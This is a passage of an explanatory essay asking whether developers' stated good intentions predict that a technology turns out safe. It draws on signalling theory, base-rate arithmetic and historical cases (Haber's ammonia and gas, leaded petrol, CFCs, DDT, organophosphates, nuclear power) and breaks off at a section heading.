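# Does developers' good intent predict whether a powerful technology turns out safe?

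## What would it mean for good intent to predict a safe technology?

Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) often say they do it for the good of humanity, and people outside those companies have to decide how much that tells them about the risk. They get little help from the law. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, describes risk management in the field as still largely voluntary, with a few regulatory regimes beginning to require some of it.

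Like AI developers today, the makers of pesticides, nuclear reactors and social networks announced good purposes, and we can now compare those purposes with what happened. To do that, we first have to define "they meant well" and "it was safe", because each can mean several things.

### Purpose, intent and practice

A developer's *stated purpose* is what it publicly says a technology or organisation is for. Its *intent* is what it actually wants to bring about, which may be different. Its *safety practice* is what it does to prevent harm, such as testing, reporting faults and delaying a release. For example, a restaurant may print "your health comes first" on its menu, and its owner may sincerely want nobody to fall ill, while the kitchen fridge runs four degrees too warm. A customer can read the menu and an inspector can measure the fridge, but nobody can measure what the owner wants, so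 people usually infer intent from words and conduct.

Developers can make a technology unsafe without wishing anyone harm. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) describes a fatal crash in 2018 involving Uber's self-driving car. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, although commentators had first blamed its vision system. Engineers had switched the emergency brake off because they feared that an oversensitive system would make their car look bad beside competitors' cars. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. Nothing in this account suggests that anyone at Uber wished to harm a stranger, and an observer who knew only that would not have known that the brake was off.

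Companies that make the same promises can also behave very differently. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) compares 16 companies that made the same eight commitments. OpenAI scored 83%, Anthropic 80% and Apple 13%.

### Accidents, side effects and misuse

A car can do harm in three ways. An *accident* is a failure in operation, such as the brakes failing on a hill. A *side effect* is damage from normal use, such as exhaust polluting the air. *Misuse* is deliberate harmful use, such as a thief driving the car through a shop window.

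Zwetsloot and Dafoe object that writing about AI risk, which often considers only accidents and misuse, leaves out technologies that do harm even though they work as designed and nobody abuses them. Their example is the European railway network before the First World War. On one prominent reading, its interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilise, which helped to start and widen the war. Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered, but the trains ran as their builders intended. The historian Melvin Kranzberg made the general point in a 1985 address, quoted in *On Kranzberg's First Law of Technology* (2022), that technical developments frequently have consequences far beyond their immediate purposes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has a comparable category, "systemic risks", for effects of widespread use such as lost jobs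 or weakened critical thinking.

In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI researcher David Krueger (2023) objects that the word "accident" makes a harm sound unforeseeable and lets developers escape blame when they should have known better. "A known side-effect is not an accident," Krueger writes, and good intentions are no excuse. Several readers replied that people are often blamed for accidents, and one cited Boeing and the 737 MAX crashes. This disagreement is mostly about blame. As a description of how harm happens, "accident" can cover both failures nobody could have foreseen and failures that resulted from gross neglect.

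The three kinds of harm matter to the question of intent because a developer can do well on one and badly on another. A machine that never breaks down may still poison a river. In cases of misuse, the damage results from the intent of someone other than the developer.

Misuse is a particular worry with a *dual-use technology*, one that serves both beneficial and harmful ends. The Conversation's *Defining dual-use research* distinguishes three senses of the term, including the split between military and civilian use. For example, technologies from industry or farming can also help to make chemical weapons. Riebe, Schmid and Reuter (2026), in *Creative Uses of Technology*, use the term broadly for anything that people can use for good and intended purposes but can also misuse to cause harm. They date its prominence to nuclear energy and atomic weapons in the 1950s, with biology following in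 the 1970s. General-purpose AI is dual-use in this broad sense, since a system that writes working software can also help to write malicious software.

### When a statement carries information

Economists call a statement *cheap talk* if the speaker loses nothing when it is false. Such a statement can still be worth listening to, as Farrell and Rabin (1996) show in *Cheap Talk* with an imaginary job applicant, Sally, and an employer, Rayco. Rayco wants to put Sally in a demanding job if her ability is high and in an undemanding one if it is low, but only Sally knows her ability.

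Suppose first that Sally would be bored in a job that is too easy and miserable in one that is too hard. Then she and Rayco want the same match, so she has no reason to lie and can simply tell Rayco her ability. Now suppose that the demanding job pays better and that Rayco can hardly monitor how well she does it. Sally wants that job whatever her ability. She would say "my ability is high" in either case, so Rayco learns nothing from hearing it. When their interests partly agree, talk can still convey some information, though only roughly. According to lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* (2024), talk conveys nothing when the speaker always wants the same response from the listener.

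A company that wants customers, regulators and recruits to think it is safe wants this whether or not it is true, much like Sally in the second story. The comparison is imperfect for two reasons. Farrell and Rabin note that people seem to lie less than game theory suggests they should. And a company whose best staff would leave if they found the claim false has something to lose by lying, so its claim is not quite cheap talk.

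A *costly signal* is an act or statement that is harder for an insincere party to produce than for a sincere one. This difference makes the signal informative, as *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) shows with simple algebra. Suppose an employer cannot tell apart two groups of workers, one worth 1 to the employer and the other worth 2. An amount *y* of schooling costs the weaker workers *y* and the stronger workers *y*/2. The employer pays a wage of 2 to anyone whose schooling meets a threshold *y\** and 1 to everyone else.

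- A weaker worker does better without schooling if 1 > 2 − *y\**, which means *y\** > 1.
- A stronger worker does better with it if 2 − *y\**/2 > 1, which means *y\** < 2.

With any threshold between 1 and 2, only the stronger workers go to school, so the employer can infer ability from the diploma even though schooling doesn't raise anyone's output in the example. If schooling cost both groups the same, both would make the same choice, and the employer could learn nothing about ability from the diploma, however much it cost.

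CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, applied the idea to AI in a 2023 brief. It lists four ways for a developer or government to make a signal costly:

- tying hands, by making public commitments that are embarrassing to break
- sunk costs, which the sender pays from the start, as with large test facilities
- instalment costs, which fall due later, as with continuing verification
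- reducible costs, which the sender pays up front but may recover, as with investment in models whose workings people can interpret

CSET counts a signal as costly if the sender loses something by backing down. Spence's condition is stricter because it requires the signal to be harder for a careless company to send than for a careful one. If both could afford a testing laboratory equally easily, building one would not show which company was careful, even if it cost a billion dollars.

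Pledges are also hard to interpret because of *self-selection*, the bias that arises when those who join a scheme or make a pledge already differ from those who do not. In the comparison of White House commitments, the high scorers tended to be companies that had signed early. We cannot tell from the scores whether signing changed how these companies behaved, or whether they signed first because they already did most of what the pledge required.

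### What "predict" means

Evidence predicts an outcome if learning it changes the probability of that outcome. The numbers in the table below are invented to show the arithmetic, and real cases are much harder to sort and count. The table also records only whether harm occurred, so a small harm and a catastrophe count the same.

*An invented example: 100 technologies by stated purpose and outcome*

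| | Proved safe | Proved harmful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated good purpose | 63 | 27 | 90 |
| No stated good purpose | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 68 | 32 | 100 |

Of the technologies with a stated good purpose, 27 in 90 (30%) prove harmful, compared with 5 in 10 (50%) of those without one. A stated good purpose therefore goes with a much lower rate of harm, and someone defending mission statements could accurately quote these percentages.

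Suppose an observer has to judge one technology from the hundred. Before learning anything about its purpose, the observer should put the chance that it is safe at 68%. If its developer states a good purpose, the observer should raise that to 70% (63 of 90). If the developer states no good purpose, the observer should lower it to 50%. The observer learns much less from a stated good purpose than from its absence, because nearly every developer states one and the observer mostly expected it.

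A single number can express how much the statement is worth. The *likelihood ratio* of a piece of evidence is how much more probable that evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Here the claim is "this technology is safe". Among the 68 safe technologies, 63 have a stated good purpose, or 92.6%. Among the 32 harmful ones, 27 do, or 84.4%. The ratio is

63/68 ÷ 27/32 ≈ 1.10

A ratio of exactly 1 would mean that the statement is uninformative, as when Sally claims high ability whether or not she has it. Multiplying the odds of safety by the ratio gives the updated odds. The odds start at 68 to 32, or 2.125, and multiplying by 1.10 raises them to about 2.33, a probability of 70%. When no purpose is stated, the ratio is 5/68 ÷ 5/32, or about 0.47, which brings the odds down to even.

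If the harm rates stay at 30% and 50% but only half of the hundred technologies come with a stated good purpose, the starting chance of safety is 60%, a stated purpose raises it to 70%, and the likelihood ratio is about 1.56. The gap in harm rates is the same as before, but a stated purpose is much stronger evidence of safety because fewer developers state one. With the original totals of 90 developers with a stated purpose and 32 harmful technologies, the link is strongest if all ten developers without one built something harmful. Even then, hearing a good purpose would raise the chance of safety only from 68% to about 76%.

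### Why a list of disasters cannot settle it

People usually argue about good intentions by listing cases in which they went wrong. Such a list covers only the 27 harmful technologies in the table that had a good purpose. It leaves out the 63 safe ones that had a good purpose and everything built without one, so nobody can use it to work out the harm rate for either group. Adding the other harmful technologies, for a total of 32, would not fix this. Of those 32, 84% had a good purpose, but so did 93% of the safe ones.

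Scholars make the same mistake. In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (1990), the political scientist Barbara Geddes examined the claim that repressing labour helps a developing country to grow. Its supporters had looked at fast growers such as Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico, and found that governments kept unions weak in all of them. Geddes scored a much wider set of developing countries, including slow growers, on a four-point scale of labour repression. The relationship disappeared, because slow growers repressed labour just as often. Geddes also warns that selection can mislead in the other direction, since a sample with only one kind of outcome can hide a real relationship.

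One reader of *Maybe there's a pattern here*, the blogger Dynomight's essay about inventors whose work ended up in war, objected that its six examples were "clearly selected for illustrating the relevant theme" and could only be a starting point for a fuller analysis. Dynomight disclaimed any simple conclusion. Lists of successes are no better as evidence. *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* describes how people who study only the firms that survived come to hold false beliefs about what makes a firm do well.

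Even a complete catalogue of technologies might not be enough to show whether good intent predicts safety. Geddes imagines a sixteenth-century military innovation so important that states without it were conquered and absorbed. A researcher sampling eighteenth-century states would find it in every one, and so could learn nothing about its value. Cautious developers may likewise abandon dangerous projects early, leaving little trace of them. A catalogue of what reached the market would then understate what caution achieved.

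Individual cases can't show how often well-meant technologies cause harm, but they are still useful. One well-meant disaster is enough to refute the claim that good intent guarantees safety, and studying a case closely can show how the harm came about.

### Failing to predict and having no effect

If a fair count found no link between intent and outcome, that would not show that intent makes no difference. Every house fire needs oxygen, but knowing that a house contains oxygen does not help an insurer predict whether it will burn, because every house does. Similarly, if almost all developers mean well, good intent could make technologies much safer overall and still not help predict which ones will turn out harmful.

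Good intent can also reduce harm without predicting it overall, because other differences between developers can cancel out its effect. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that good intent cuts the rate of harm from 60% to 40% in a hazardous field and from 20% to 10% in a mild one. Well-meaning developers, drawn to hard problems like curing disease, build 60 technologies in the hazardous field and 30 in the mild one. That produces 24 + 3 = 27 harmful technologies out of 90, or 30%. The other developers build 10 in the hazardous field and 30 in the mild one, which produces 6 + 6 = 12 harmful technologies out of 40. The overall rate is 30% for both groups, even though good intent lowers it within each field. Geddes makes the same reservation about labour repression, noting that a simple two-way comparison cannot disprove the hypothesis because controlling for other variables might reveal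 a relationship.

The reverse happens too. Self-selection can make a pledge a good predictor of careful conduct even if signing it changes nobody's behaviour.

There are arguments for and against expecting intent to have much effect. The economist Matt Clancy, in *When Technology Goes Bad*, observes that people who develop a technology for beneficial use have an advantage because they can work in the open, which over the long run tends to give better tools to those trying to stop harmful technologies. He adds that such tendencies have never been strong enough to guarantee a good result. Andrew Lippman, in *Better natures*, a short piece for the MIT Media Lab, argues that society's will is stronger than the inventor's, and cites the telegraph, television and the internet as inventions that outgrew their original purposes. If Lippman is right, a developer's intent should matter less as a technology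 spreads. But a technology can outgrow its inventor's purpose without becoming harmful. The internet spread beyond scientific research and brought much that people value along with the damage.

A regulator or investor judging a company from outside needs to know whether its declared purpose predicts how safe its technology will be. The answer could reasonably be different for a founder, who is deciding whether to take that purpose seriously and needs to know whether doing so would change the outcome.

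## What became of chemicals and pesticides invented to do good?

Chemistry is a good field for comparing inventors' purposes with results, because the inventors left speeches, letters and contracts, and researchers have had decades to count the people the products fed or killed. The cases below describe what the inventors said they wanted, who warned them, and what eventually limited the damage.

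### Ammonia: fertiliser, explosives and gas

Crops need nitrogen, and air is mostly nitrogen, but most crops cannot use it in that form. In 1898 the British chemist William Crookes warned that wheat harvests would fall short of demand unless chemists learned to make fertiliser from the air. The German chemist Fritz Haber found a way by combining nitrogen with hydrogen to make ammonia, and he showed the process to the chemical company BASF in 1909. By 1913, factories were making several tons of ammonia a day, according to the New World Encyclopedia's *Fritz Haber*.

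The recorded purpose of Haber's work was to increase food production. When he received the Nobel Prize in Chemistry, Ekstrand (1920) introduced the work in the *Award ceremony speech* by explaining why richer harvests need added fertiliser. Erisman and colleagues (2008) write that Haber also wanted to provide raw material for explosives, a motive he left out of his prize lecture. He gave that lecture after Germany had lost a war in which his reputation had suffered badly, so it is weak evidence of what he wanted in 1909.

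Synthetic fertiliser did produce the food it was meant to. Our World in Data's *How many people does synthetic fertilizer feed?* collects published estimates, which mostly agree, and puts the share of people alive today who depend on synthetic fertiliser at just under half. In a world of more than eight billion, that is about four billion people. The number is uncertain because nobody knows how far people would have adapted without synthetic nitrogen, for example by eating less meat or ploughing more land.

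Fertiliser also has a large side effect. Crops absorb only part of it, and much of the rest washes into rivers and seas, where it feeds algae that use up the oxygen fish need. About 150% more new reactive nitrogen enters the environment each year than before industrialisation, according to GRID-Arendal's *Production of nitrogen fertilizer in relation to world population*.

Explosives, like fertiliser, need nitrogen compounds. During the First World War, an Allied blockade cut off Germany's imports of mineral nitrates, and ammonia from Haber's process helped German factories keep making munitions. Haber also organised the German army's chlorine attack at Ypres in April 1915, the first large gas attack of the war. He argued that gas would save lives by bringing victory sooner. Both sides adopted gas, which killed roughly 90,000 people, and the war lasted another three and a half years.

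Haber's wife, the chemist Clara Immerwahr, killed herself soon after his return from Ypres. Many people have seen her death as a protest against gas warfare, though the encyclopedia entry *Haber, Fritz* notes that the evidence is inconclusive. Haber never expressed regret for his military work.

People often attribute to Haber the maxim that a scientist belongs to humanity in peacetime and to his country in war. Whether or not he said it, it fits his career. His priorities changed when war came, so someone could have judged correctly in 1909 that he sincerely wanted to feed people and still have had no reason to expect the gas attack at Ypres.

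After the First World War, chemists at Fritz Haber's institute worked on cyanide fumigants to kill insects in ships and grain stores. The SS later used a successor product, Zyklon B, to murder about a million people, most of them at Auschwitz. Haber had not intended this use. He came from a Jewish family, left Germany in 1933 and died the next year, and some of his relatives later died in the camps.

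The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of gas in war, and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 banned possessing chemical weapons. Fertiliser is too useful to ban, so governments mostly try to reduce waste, such as by limiting how much farmers spread near water.

### Leaded petrol

Thomas Midgley, an American engineer at General Motors (GM), led the work on both leaded petrol and the gases that later damaged the ozone layer. The work on leaded petrol began with "knock", a fault in car engines in which part of the fuel ignites at the wrong moment and wastes power. In December 1921 Midgley's laboratory found that a few grams of tetraethyl lead in each gallon of petrol prevented knock. Engineers could then build engines that got more power from the same fuel, at a time when many people feared that oil would soon run short.

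GM and its partners said they were conserving petrol and making cars more efficient, but they also expected large profits. According to *ETHYL* (Kovarik, 2005), Midgley calculated in 1923 that the lead additive could capture a fifth of the petrol market and earn about $36 million a year. The laboratory had found at least one additive that was technically better than lead, but treating a gallon with lead cost only a penny. GM sold the product as "Ethyl", leaving lead out of the name.

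The company received warnings before leaded petrol went on sale in February 1923. Physicians had known for centuries that lead was poisonous, and the chemist Charles Kraus, who had worked on tetraethyl lead for years, called it "a creeping and malicious poison". In October 1922 another chemist, William Mansfield Clark, warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust would probably hang low over busy roads. The Surgeon General then asked DuPont, GM's partner, whether anyone had considered the public's health. Midgley replied that they had considered it very seriously, although "no actual experimental data has been taken", but he was confident that the average street would have too little lead to detect.

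GM paid the US Bureau of Mines for a study. Rosner and Markowitz, in *A 'Gift of God'?*, follow the contract through three versions. In September 1923 the bureau was fairly free to report its final conclusions. By June 1924 it had to submit manuscripts to GM for "comment and criticism". Two months later the newly formed Ethyl Corporation asked to add "approval" to that phrase, and the bureau agreed. Bureau officials avoided the word "lead" in their own letters in case they leaked to newspapers.

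In late October 1924, five of the 49 workers at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey that made the additive died within days, and 35 others suffered tremors, hallucinations and other signs of severe poisoning. Midgley blamed the workers for ignoring instructions. To show reporters that the liquid was harmless, he washed his hands in it and said he was "not taking any chance whatever". About a year earlier, he had taken a long holiday in Florida to recover from lead poisoning. The day after the fifth death, the Bureau of Mines released findings that motorists' exhaust posed little danger to the public.

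The deaths were accidents in manufacturing, but in May 1925 the Surgeon General called a conference on whether normal use would slowly poison everyone else. Frank Howard of the Ethyl Corporation described the additive as an "apparent gift of God". Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public and the government noticed. He wanted manufacturers to prove such a substance harmless before selling it. Most of the public health experts present disagreed and thought it unfair to ban a useful product without firm evidence that it hurt people.

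Ethyl suspended sales while a committee of scientists investigated. The committee examined 252 drivers, garage hands and factory workers, and concluded seven months later that there were "no good grounds" for a ban. It also warned that longer exposure might cause chronic disease that its short study could not detect, and asked for public money for further studies. The government never ran them. Rosner and Markowitz recount that, for decades, Ethyl and scientists it employed did the research instead.

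Some of the additive's defenders may have believed in it. Emery Hayhurst, a respected Ohio health official, conceded in a private letter that he could "quite agree" with a colleague who wanted lead kept out of the human body, but he feared that "human progress cannot go on under such restrictions". Hayhurst was also a paid consultant to Ethyl while advising a workers' health group that opposed it and did not know about the consultancy. It is unclear from his letter how much his judgment came from conviction and how much from being paid.

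According to Kovarik, leaded petrol was off the US market by 1986 and the European market by about 2000. Algeria, the last country to sell it for ordinary cars, stopped in 2021. Michael McFarland and colleagues estimated in 2022 that Americans alive in 2015 had lost a total of 824 million IQ points to lead from petrol, or between two and three points each.

Lead from all sources, including paint, batteries and cookware, still kills people, mainly through heart disease. The World Health Organization attributes more than 1.5 million deaths in 2021 to lead. In a 2023 study for the World Bank, Bjorn Larsen and Ernesto Sánchez-Triana estimated 5.5 million deaths for 2019. Their estimate is so much higher mostly because they counted more of the ways lead may damage the heart and blood vessels.

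### CFCs and the ozone layer

Midgley's second famous invention made refrigerators safer. In the 1920s they used gases that were poisonous, flammable or both, and leaks sometimes killed people in their homes. In 1928 Midgley and his colleagues turned to chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which don't burn and are barely toxic. He demonstrated this to chemists in 1930 by inhaling some of the gas and blowing out a candle with it.

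Midgley's candle demonstration was fair evidence that CFCs were safe in a kitchen, but his hand-washing demonstration six years earlier had been misleading about tetraethyl lead. Both audiences watched the same confident inventor expose himself to his own product, and neither could have told from the demonstrations alone which product was dangerous.

CFCs made refrigeration and air conditioning much safer, and manufacturers later used them in spray cans and foam. Their stability made leaks harmless in the home, but it also allowed them to damage the ozone layer. Almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks CFCs down, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits them and releases chlorine. Some 20 kilometres up, the chlorine destroys ozone, the gas that shields life from much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation.

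In 1930 nobody had the instruments to detect CFCs in the open air or the chemistry to predict what they would do there. Even the British scientist James Lovelock, who first measured them across the Atlantic in the early 1970s, wrote that they posed no conceivable hazard. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out the danger to ozone in 1974. In 1985 scientists reported a growing hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and an expedition the following year traced it to CFCs (Winn, 2026, *A regulatory loophole could delay ozone recovery by years*). In 1987 governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which restricts these chemicals.

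The treaty has worked unusually well. Countries have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty. The ozone hole still varies widely with the weather. In 2025 it was one of the smallest in recent decades, according to the UN's weather agency, WMO (2026). In 2026 an unusually strong ring of polar winds made it the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring. The US atmospheric agency, NOAA (2026), reported that it would have been one to two million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals were still at their 2000 peak.

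Under the policies in force in 2022, WMO expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. In 2006, scientists forecast that ozone-destroying chlorine and bromine in the stratosphere would return to pre-1980 levels by 2049, but by 2022 they had pushed that date back to 2066, according to the University of Maryland's *High Emissions from Feedstocks and Aged Equipment are Delaying Ozone Recovery*.

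Recovery may take longer still because of an exemption. The treaty lets factories use ozone-depleting chemicals as ingredients for other products, since experts thought that only about 0.5% would leak. Winn reports that monitoring now suggests about 3.6% does. If that continues, the ozone layer should return to its 1980 state in 2073, compared with 2066 if only 0.5% leaked. The original estimate rested partly on the reasonable assumption that companies would prevent leaks because they lose money from them, but nobody had measured how much escaped.

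### DDT

The Swiss chemist Paul Müller discovered in 1939 that DDT kills insects. In his 1948 Nobel lecture, he said he had been looking for an insecticide that was very toxic to insects, hardly toxic to mammals or plants, effective against as many kinds of insect as possible, long-lasting and cheap. DDT met these criteria well, but two of the properties he had wanted, long life and wide range, later caused much of the harm.

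DDT brought benefits quickly. In the winter of 1943–44, Allied health teams in Naples dusted more than a million people with DDT and other powders to kill the lice that carry typhus, and the epidemic there faded within weeks. Teams fighting malaria sprayed the inside walls of houses, where mosquitoes rest after feeding. In Ceylon, now Sri Lanka, reported malaria cases fell from nearly three million in 1946 to 17 in 1963.

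DDT very probably saved millions of lives, but nobody has a reliable total, and some estimates are too high. In 1970 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences credited it with preventing 500 million malaria deaths in little more than two decades. That is hard to believe, because it would be close to 25 million a year, about half of all deaths in the world at the time.

Most of the ecological harm came from farming, which used far more DDT than house spraying did. DDT and its breakdown products last for years and collect in fat, so they become more concentrated at each step from insects or fish to the birds that eat them. In 1967 the British ecologist Derek Ratcliffe showed that the eggshells of peregrine falcons and some other birds of prey had thinned abruptly from the late 1940s, when farmers began using DDT. The thin shells broke in the nest, and populations collapsed.

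Biologists had been uneasy about DDT from the start. The entomologist Vincent Wigglesworth warned in 1945 that it killed useful insects along with pests, and biologists at the US government's wildlife agency reported the next year that spraying killed fish and birds. Rachel Carson, who had worked for the agency, brought the evidence to the public in *Silent Spring* in 1962. The early warnings were broadly right, though they did not mention eggshell thinning, which nobody had noticed yet.

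In 1972 the US Environmental Protection Agency cancelled nearly all farm uses of DDT but still allowed public health uses. The Stockholm Convention, a UN treaty on long-lasting pollutants that took effect in 2004, lets countries make and use DDT only against disease-carrying insects, under WHO guidance and where no suitable alternative is locally available. By the early 2020s India was the only country known to still make it.

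Neither of these restrictions banned DDT for malaria control, but critics argue that they caused millions of deaths by taking away the best tool against the disease. DDT did become harder to buy, and some donors were reluctant to pay for it. But mosquitoes were already evolving resistance, partly because farmers sprayed so much of it. In Ceylon, malaria came back in the late 1960s after the authorities cut back spraying because they thought they had nearly eliminated the disease. Other tools have since prevented more cases. Samir Bhatt and colleagues estimated in 2015 that malaria control had averted 663 million cases in Africa since 2000, with insecticide-treated bed nets responsible for 68% of that and indoor spraying of all kinds for about 10%.

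### Organophosphates: insecticides, nerve agents and self-poisoning

In the 1930s the German chemist Gerhard Schrader was looking for new insecticides at the company IG Farben, as part of a national effort to protect harvests and import less food. In 1936 he found an organophosphate that was extremely poisonous to insects, but he soon learned that it was just as dangerous to people, which made it useless as a farm product. German law required companies to report discoveries of possible military value, and the army took an interest in the compound. It became tabun, the first nerve agent, and Schrader's group found sarin in 1938.

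Nazi Germany made about 12,000 tonnes of tabun, a nerve agent discovered during insecticide research, but never used it in battle. In the early 1950s, British chemists searching for insecticides found an even more toxic group of compounds, which the government's weapons laboratory developed further. Iraq used nerve agents against Iranian troops and Kurdish civilians in the 1980s, the Aum Shinrikyo cult released sarin in the Tokyo underground in 1995, and a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus in 2013.

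Schrader seems at first to have been sincere about wanting to develop insecticides, and he returned to that work after the war. But his intentions hardly mattered once the army had his results. The reporting law already required the most dangerous findings to go to the army, even when they came from an honest search for pesticides.

Less toxic organophosphates became some of the world's most widely used insecticides and helped farmers protect their crops. They break down much faster than DDT, so they seemed a good replacement as governments restricted it. But many are far more poisonous to people in the short term. Spraying made farm workers ill, and in poor rural areas, where families kept pesticides at home, people in a crisis often used them to attempt suicide.

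At least 110,000 people a year killed themselves with pesticides between 2010 and 2014, about one in seven suicides worldwide, according to a 2017 review by Emma Mew and colleagues. When they allowed for under-reporting in India, their estimate rose to 168,000. The physician Jerry Jeyaratnam had already estimated in 1990 that pesticide poisoning, deliberate or not, killed about 220,000 people a year. The WHO reported in 2025 that there were 727,000 suicides by any method in 2021.

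In one of the largest trials of remedies for pesticide self-poisoning, Melissa Pearson and colleagues gave lockable storage boxes to farming households in 90 villages in rural Sri Lanka and compared them with 90 villages that received none. The boxes made no detectable difference to the rate of self-poisoning. The idea was humane and plausible, and without the trial governments might have kept paying for it.

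Bans on the most toxic products have worked much better. Many suicidal crises pass quickly, so people who survive one often go on living. Sri Lanka withdrew the most hazardous pesticides in stages from the 1980s, and its suicide rate fell by about 70% after a peak in 1995. WHO credits the bans with saving some 93,000 lives by 2015. David Gunnell and colleagues found that the timing of the first decade of the fall did not match changes in unemployment, alcohol misuse, divorce or the civil war. In South Korea, pesticide suicides halved within two years after the government banned a single weedkiller in 2011–12.

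Gamini Manuweera and colleagues found no drop in Sri Lankan crop yields that they could link to the pesticide bans. Manufacturers could therefore have withdrawn the worst products earlier with little harm to agriculture, though each would have risked losing sales to competitors that kept selling theirs. The chemical industry's own safety programme, Responsible Care, relied on voluntary action by companies.

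### Which of these harms could goodwill have prevented?

If GM had cared as much about strangers' health as about its own success, it would probably have avoided the harm from leaded petrol, even without knowing more than it did. Specialists had told the company about the danger before the first sale, and its laboratory had other ways to stop engine knock. GM could also have asked Henderson to study the additive on his own terms. He had turned down its offer because it would not have given him enough freedom.

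In 1925 nobody could prove that exhaust from leaded petrol was harming the public, and no company could stay in business if it abandoned every product that someone had warned about. But the committee that cleared leaded petrol had named the missing evidence and asked for money to collect it. A company with real concern for the public could have paid for that research and left the results to independent scientists. Instead, Americans went on burning leaded petrol for another sixty years.

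In 1930, more concern for others would have given engineers more reason to adopt CFCs, because the gases CFCs replaced were killing people. Preventing the harm CFCs caused would have required either knowledge of the upper atmosphere that scientists acquired only four decades later or a general rule against releasing large amounts of any long-lasting chemical. Such a rule would also have covered DDT, but it would have seemed perverse at a time when chemists regarded stability as a virtue.

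After 1974, ignorance no longer fully excused CFC makers. DuPont, the largest of them, promised in 1975 newspaper advertisements to stop production if reputable evidence showed that CFCs endangered health by depleting the ozone layer. For years it maintained that the evidence fell short, which was defensible at first because the science was uncertain. In early March 1988, months after governments had signed the Montreal Protocol, its chairman told three US senators that the evidence still did not justify a dramatic cut. Less than three weeks later, after a NASA-led panel reported ozone losses well beyond Antarctica, DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs.

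## Did the peaceful purpose of nuclear power make it safe?

By December 1953, the United States had set off 42 nuclear test explosions, and the Soviet Union had the bomb too. That month, in his *Atoms for Peace* speech to the United Nations, US President Eisenhower (1953) proposed that governments give some of their uranium and other fissionable material to a new international agency. The agency would guard the material and distribute it for peaceful use in farming, medicine and especially electricity generation in "the power-starved areas of the world". Eisenhower hoped the plan would also shrink the stockpiles available for bombs and give the rival powers something constructive to talk about.

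Eisenhower's speech contains almost nothing about reactor safety. His one technical assurance was that scientists could protect the agency's store of nuclear material from seizure. He also considered it an advantage that the plan could begin without a worldwide inspection system, which governments would have argued over.

The agency opened in 1957 as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), but it never held a large stock of bomb material. The American stockpile grew from about 1,200 warheads in 1953 to more than 18,000 in 1960. In his diary the week of the speech, Eisenhower wrote that the United States could give up two or three times as much material as the Soviet Union and still improve its relative position. He may have sincerely hoped for peace, but he also had a military motive that he left out of the speech.

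Nuclear plants supply about 9% of the world's electricity. They can do harm through accidents, when a reactor fails, and through misuse, when a government uses civilian nuclear technology to develop weapons.

### Deaths per unit of electricity

People build coal, gas, wind, solar and nuclear plants for the same purpose, but their death rates differ widely. Our World in Data estimates the deaths per terawatt-hour, roughly the electricity that 150,000 people in the European Union use in a year, at 24.6 for coal, 2.8 for gas, 0.04 for wind, 0.03 for nuclear and 0.02 for solar. The differences between wind, nuclear and solar are too small to mean much, but coal kills hundreds of times as many people per terawatt-hour as any of them.

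The nuclear figure is the total deaths from the Chernobyl accident of 1986 (433) and the Fukushima accident of 2011 (2,314), divided by the 96,876 terawatt-hours that the world's nuclear plants produced between 1965 and 2021. Nearly all the Fukushima deaths came from the evacuation, which moved frail patients out of hospitals and care homes. The Japanese government has attributed only one death to radiation. The figure excludes lung cancer deaths among uranium miners.

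The Chernobyl death toll is the disputed part. Two workers died in the explosion, and 28 more people died of radiation sickness within months. Thyroid cancer then rose among people who had drunk contaminated milk as children, and most of the 433 deaths are estimated deaths from that cancer. Millions of other Europeans received small doses of radiation. Any extra cancers among them would be too few to detect among the cancers that people get anyway, so researchers estimate the number by adding up everyone's doses and multiplying the total by a risk per unit of dose. For example, a combined dose of 600,000 sieverts at a 5% risk of fatal cancer per sievert gives 30,000 deaths. This method assumes that risk is proportional to dose, even at tiny doses. If doses below some threshold are harmless, most of those deaths never happen.

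The estimates therefore vary with the population counted and the risk assumed. In 2005 a group of UN agencies expected up to 4,000 deaths among the 600,000 most exposed people. Elisabeth Cardis and colleagues estimated 16,000 across Europe by 2065, with a plausible range from 6,700 to 38,000. Ian Fairlie and David Sumner put the total at 30,000 to 60,000. Alexey Yablokov and colleagues claimed 985,000 by 2004, but reviewers objected that they had blamed radiation for almost any rise in deaths in the affected regions.

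*Nuclear deaths per terawatt-hour under different Chernobyl tolls, with Fukushima kept at 2,314*

| Source of the Chernobyl toll | Chernobyl deaths | Deaths per terawatt-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Our World in Data | 433 | 0.03 |
| UN agencies | 4,000 | 0.07 |
| Cardis and colleagues | 16,000 | 0.19 |
| Fairlie and Sumner, upper figure | 60,000 | 0.64 |
| Yablokov and colleagues | 985,000 | 10.2 |

The middle rows are the fairest comparison with coal, because researchers also calculate most coal deaths from small exposures, in that case to polluted air. In those rows, nuclear power looks several times deadlier than wind or solar but still far safer than gas. Chernobyl would have had to kill about 270,000 people to make nuclear power as deadly as gas, and about 2.4 million to make it as deadly as coal.

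A death rate also leaves out much of the harm from a nuclear accident. Chernobyl drove some 350,000 people from their homes and Fukushima about 160,000. Because two accidents account for the entire death rate, one more bad accident could raise it a great deal.

### One purpose, several kinds of reactor

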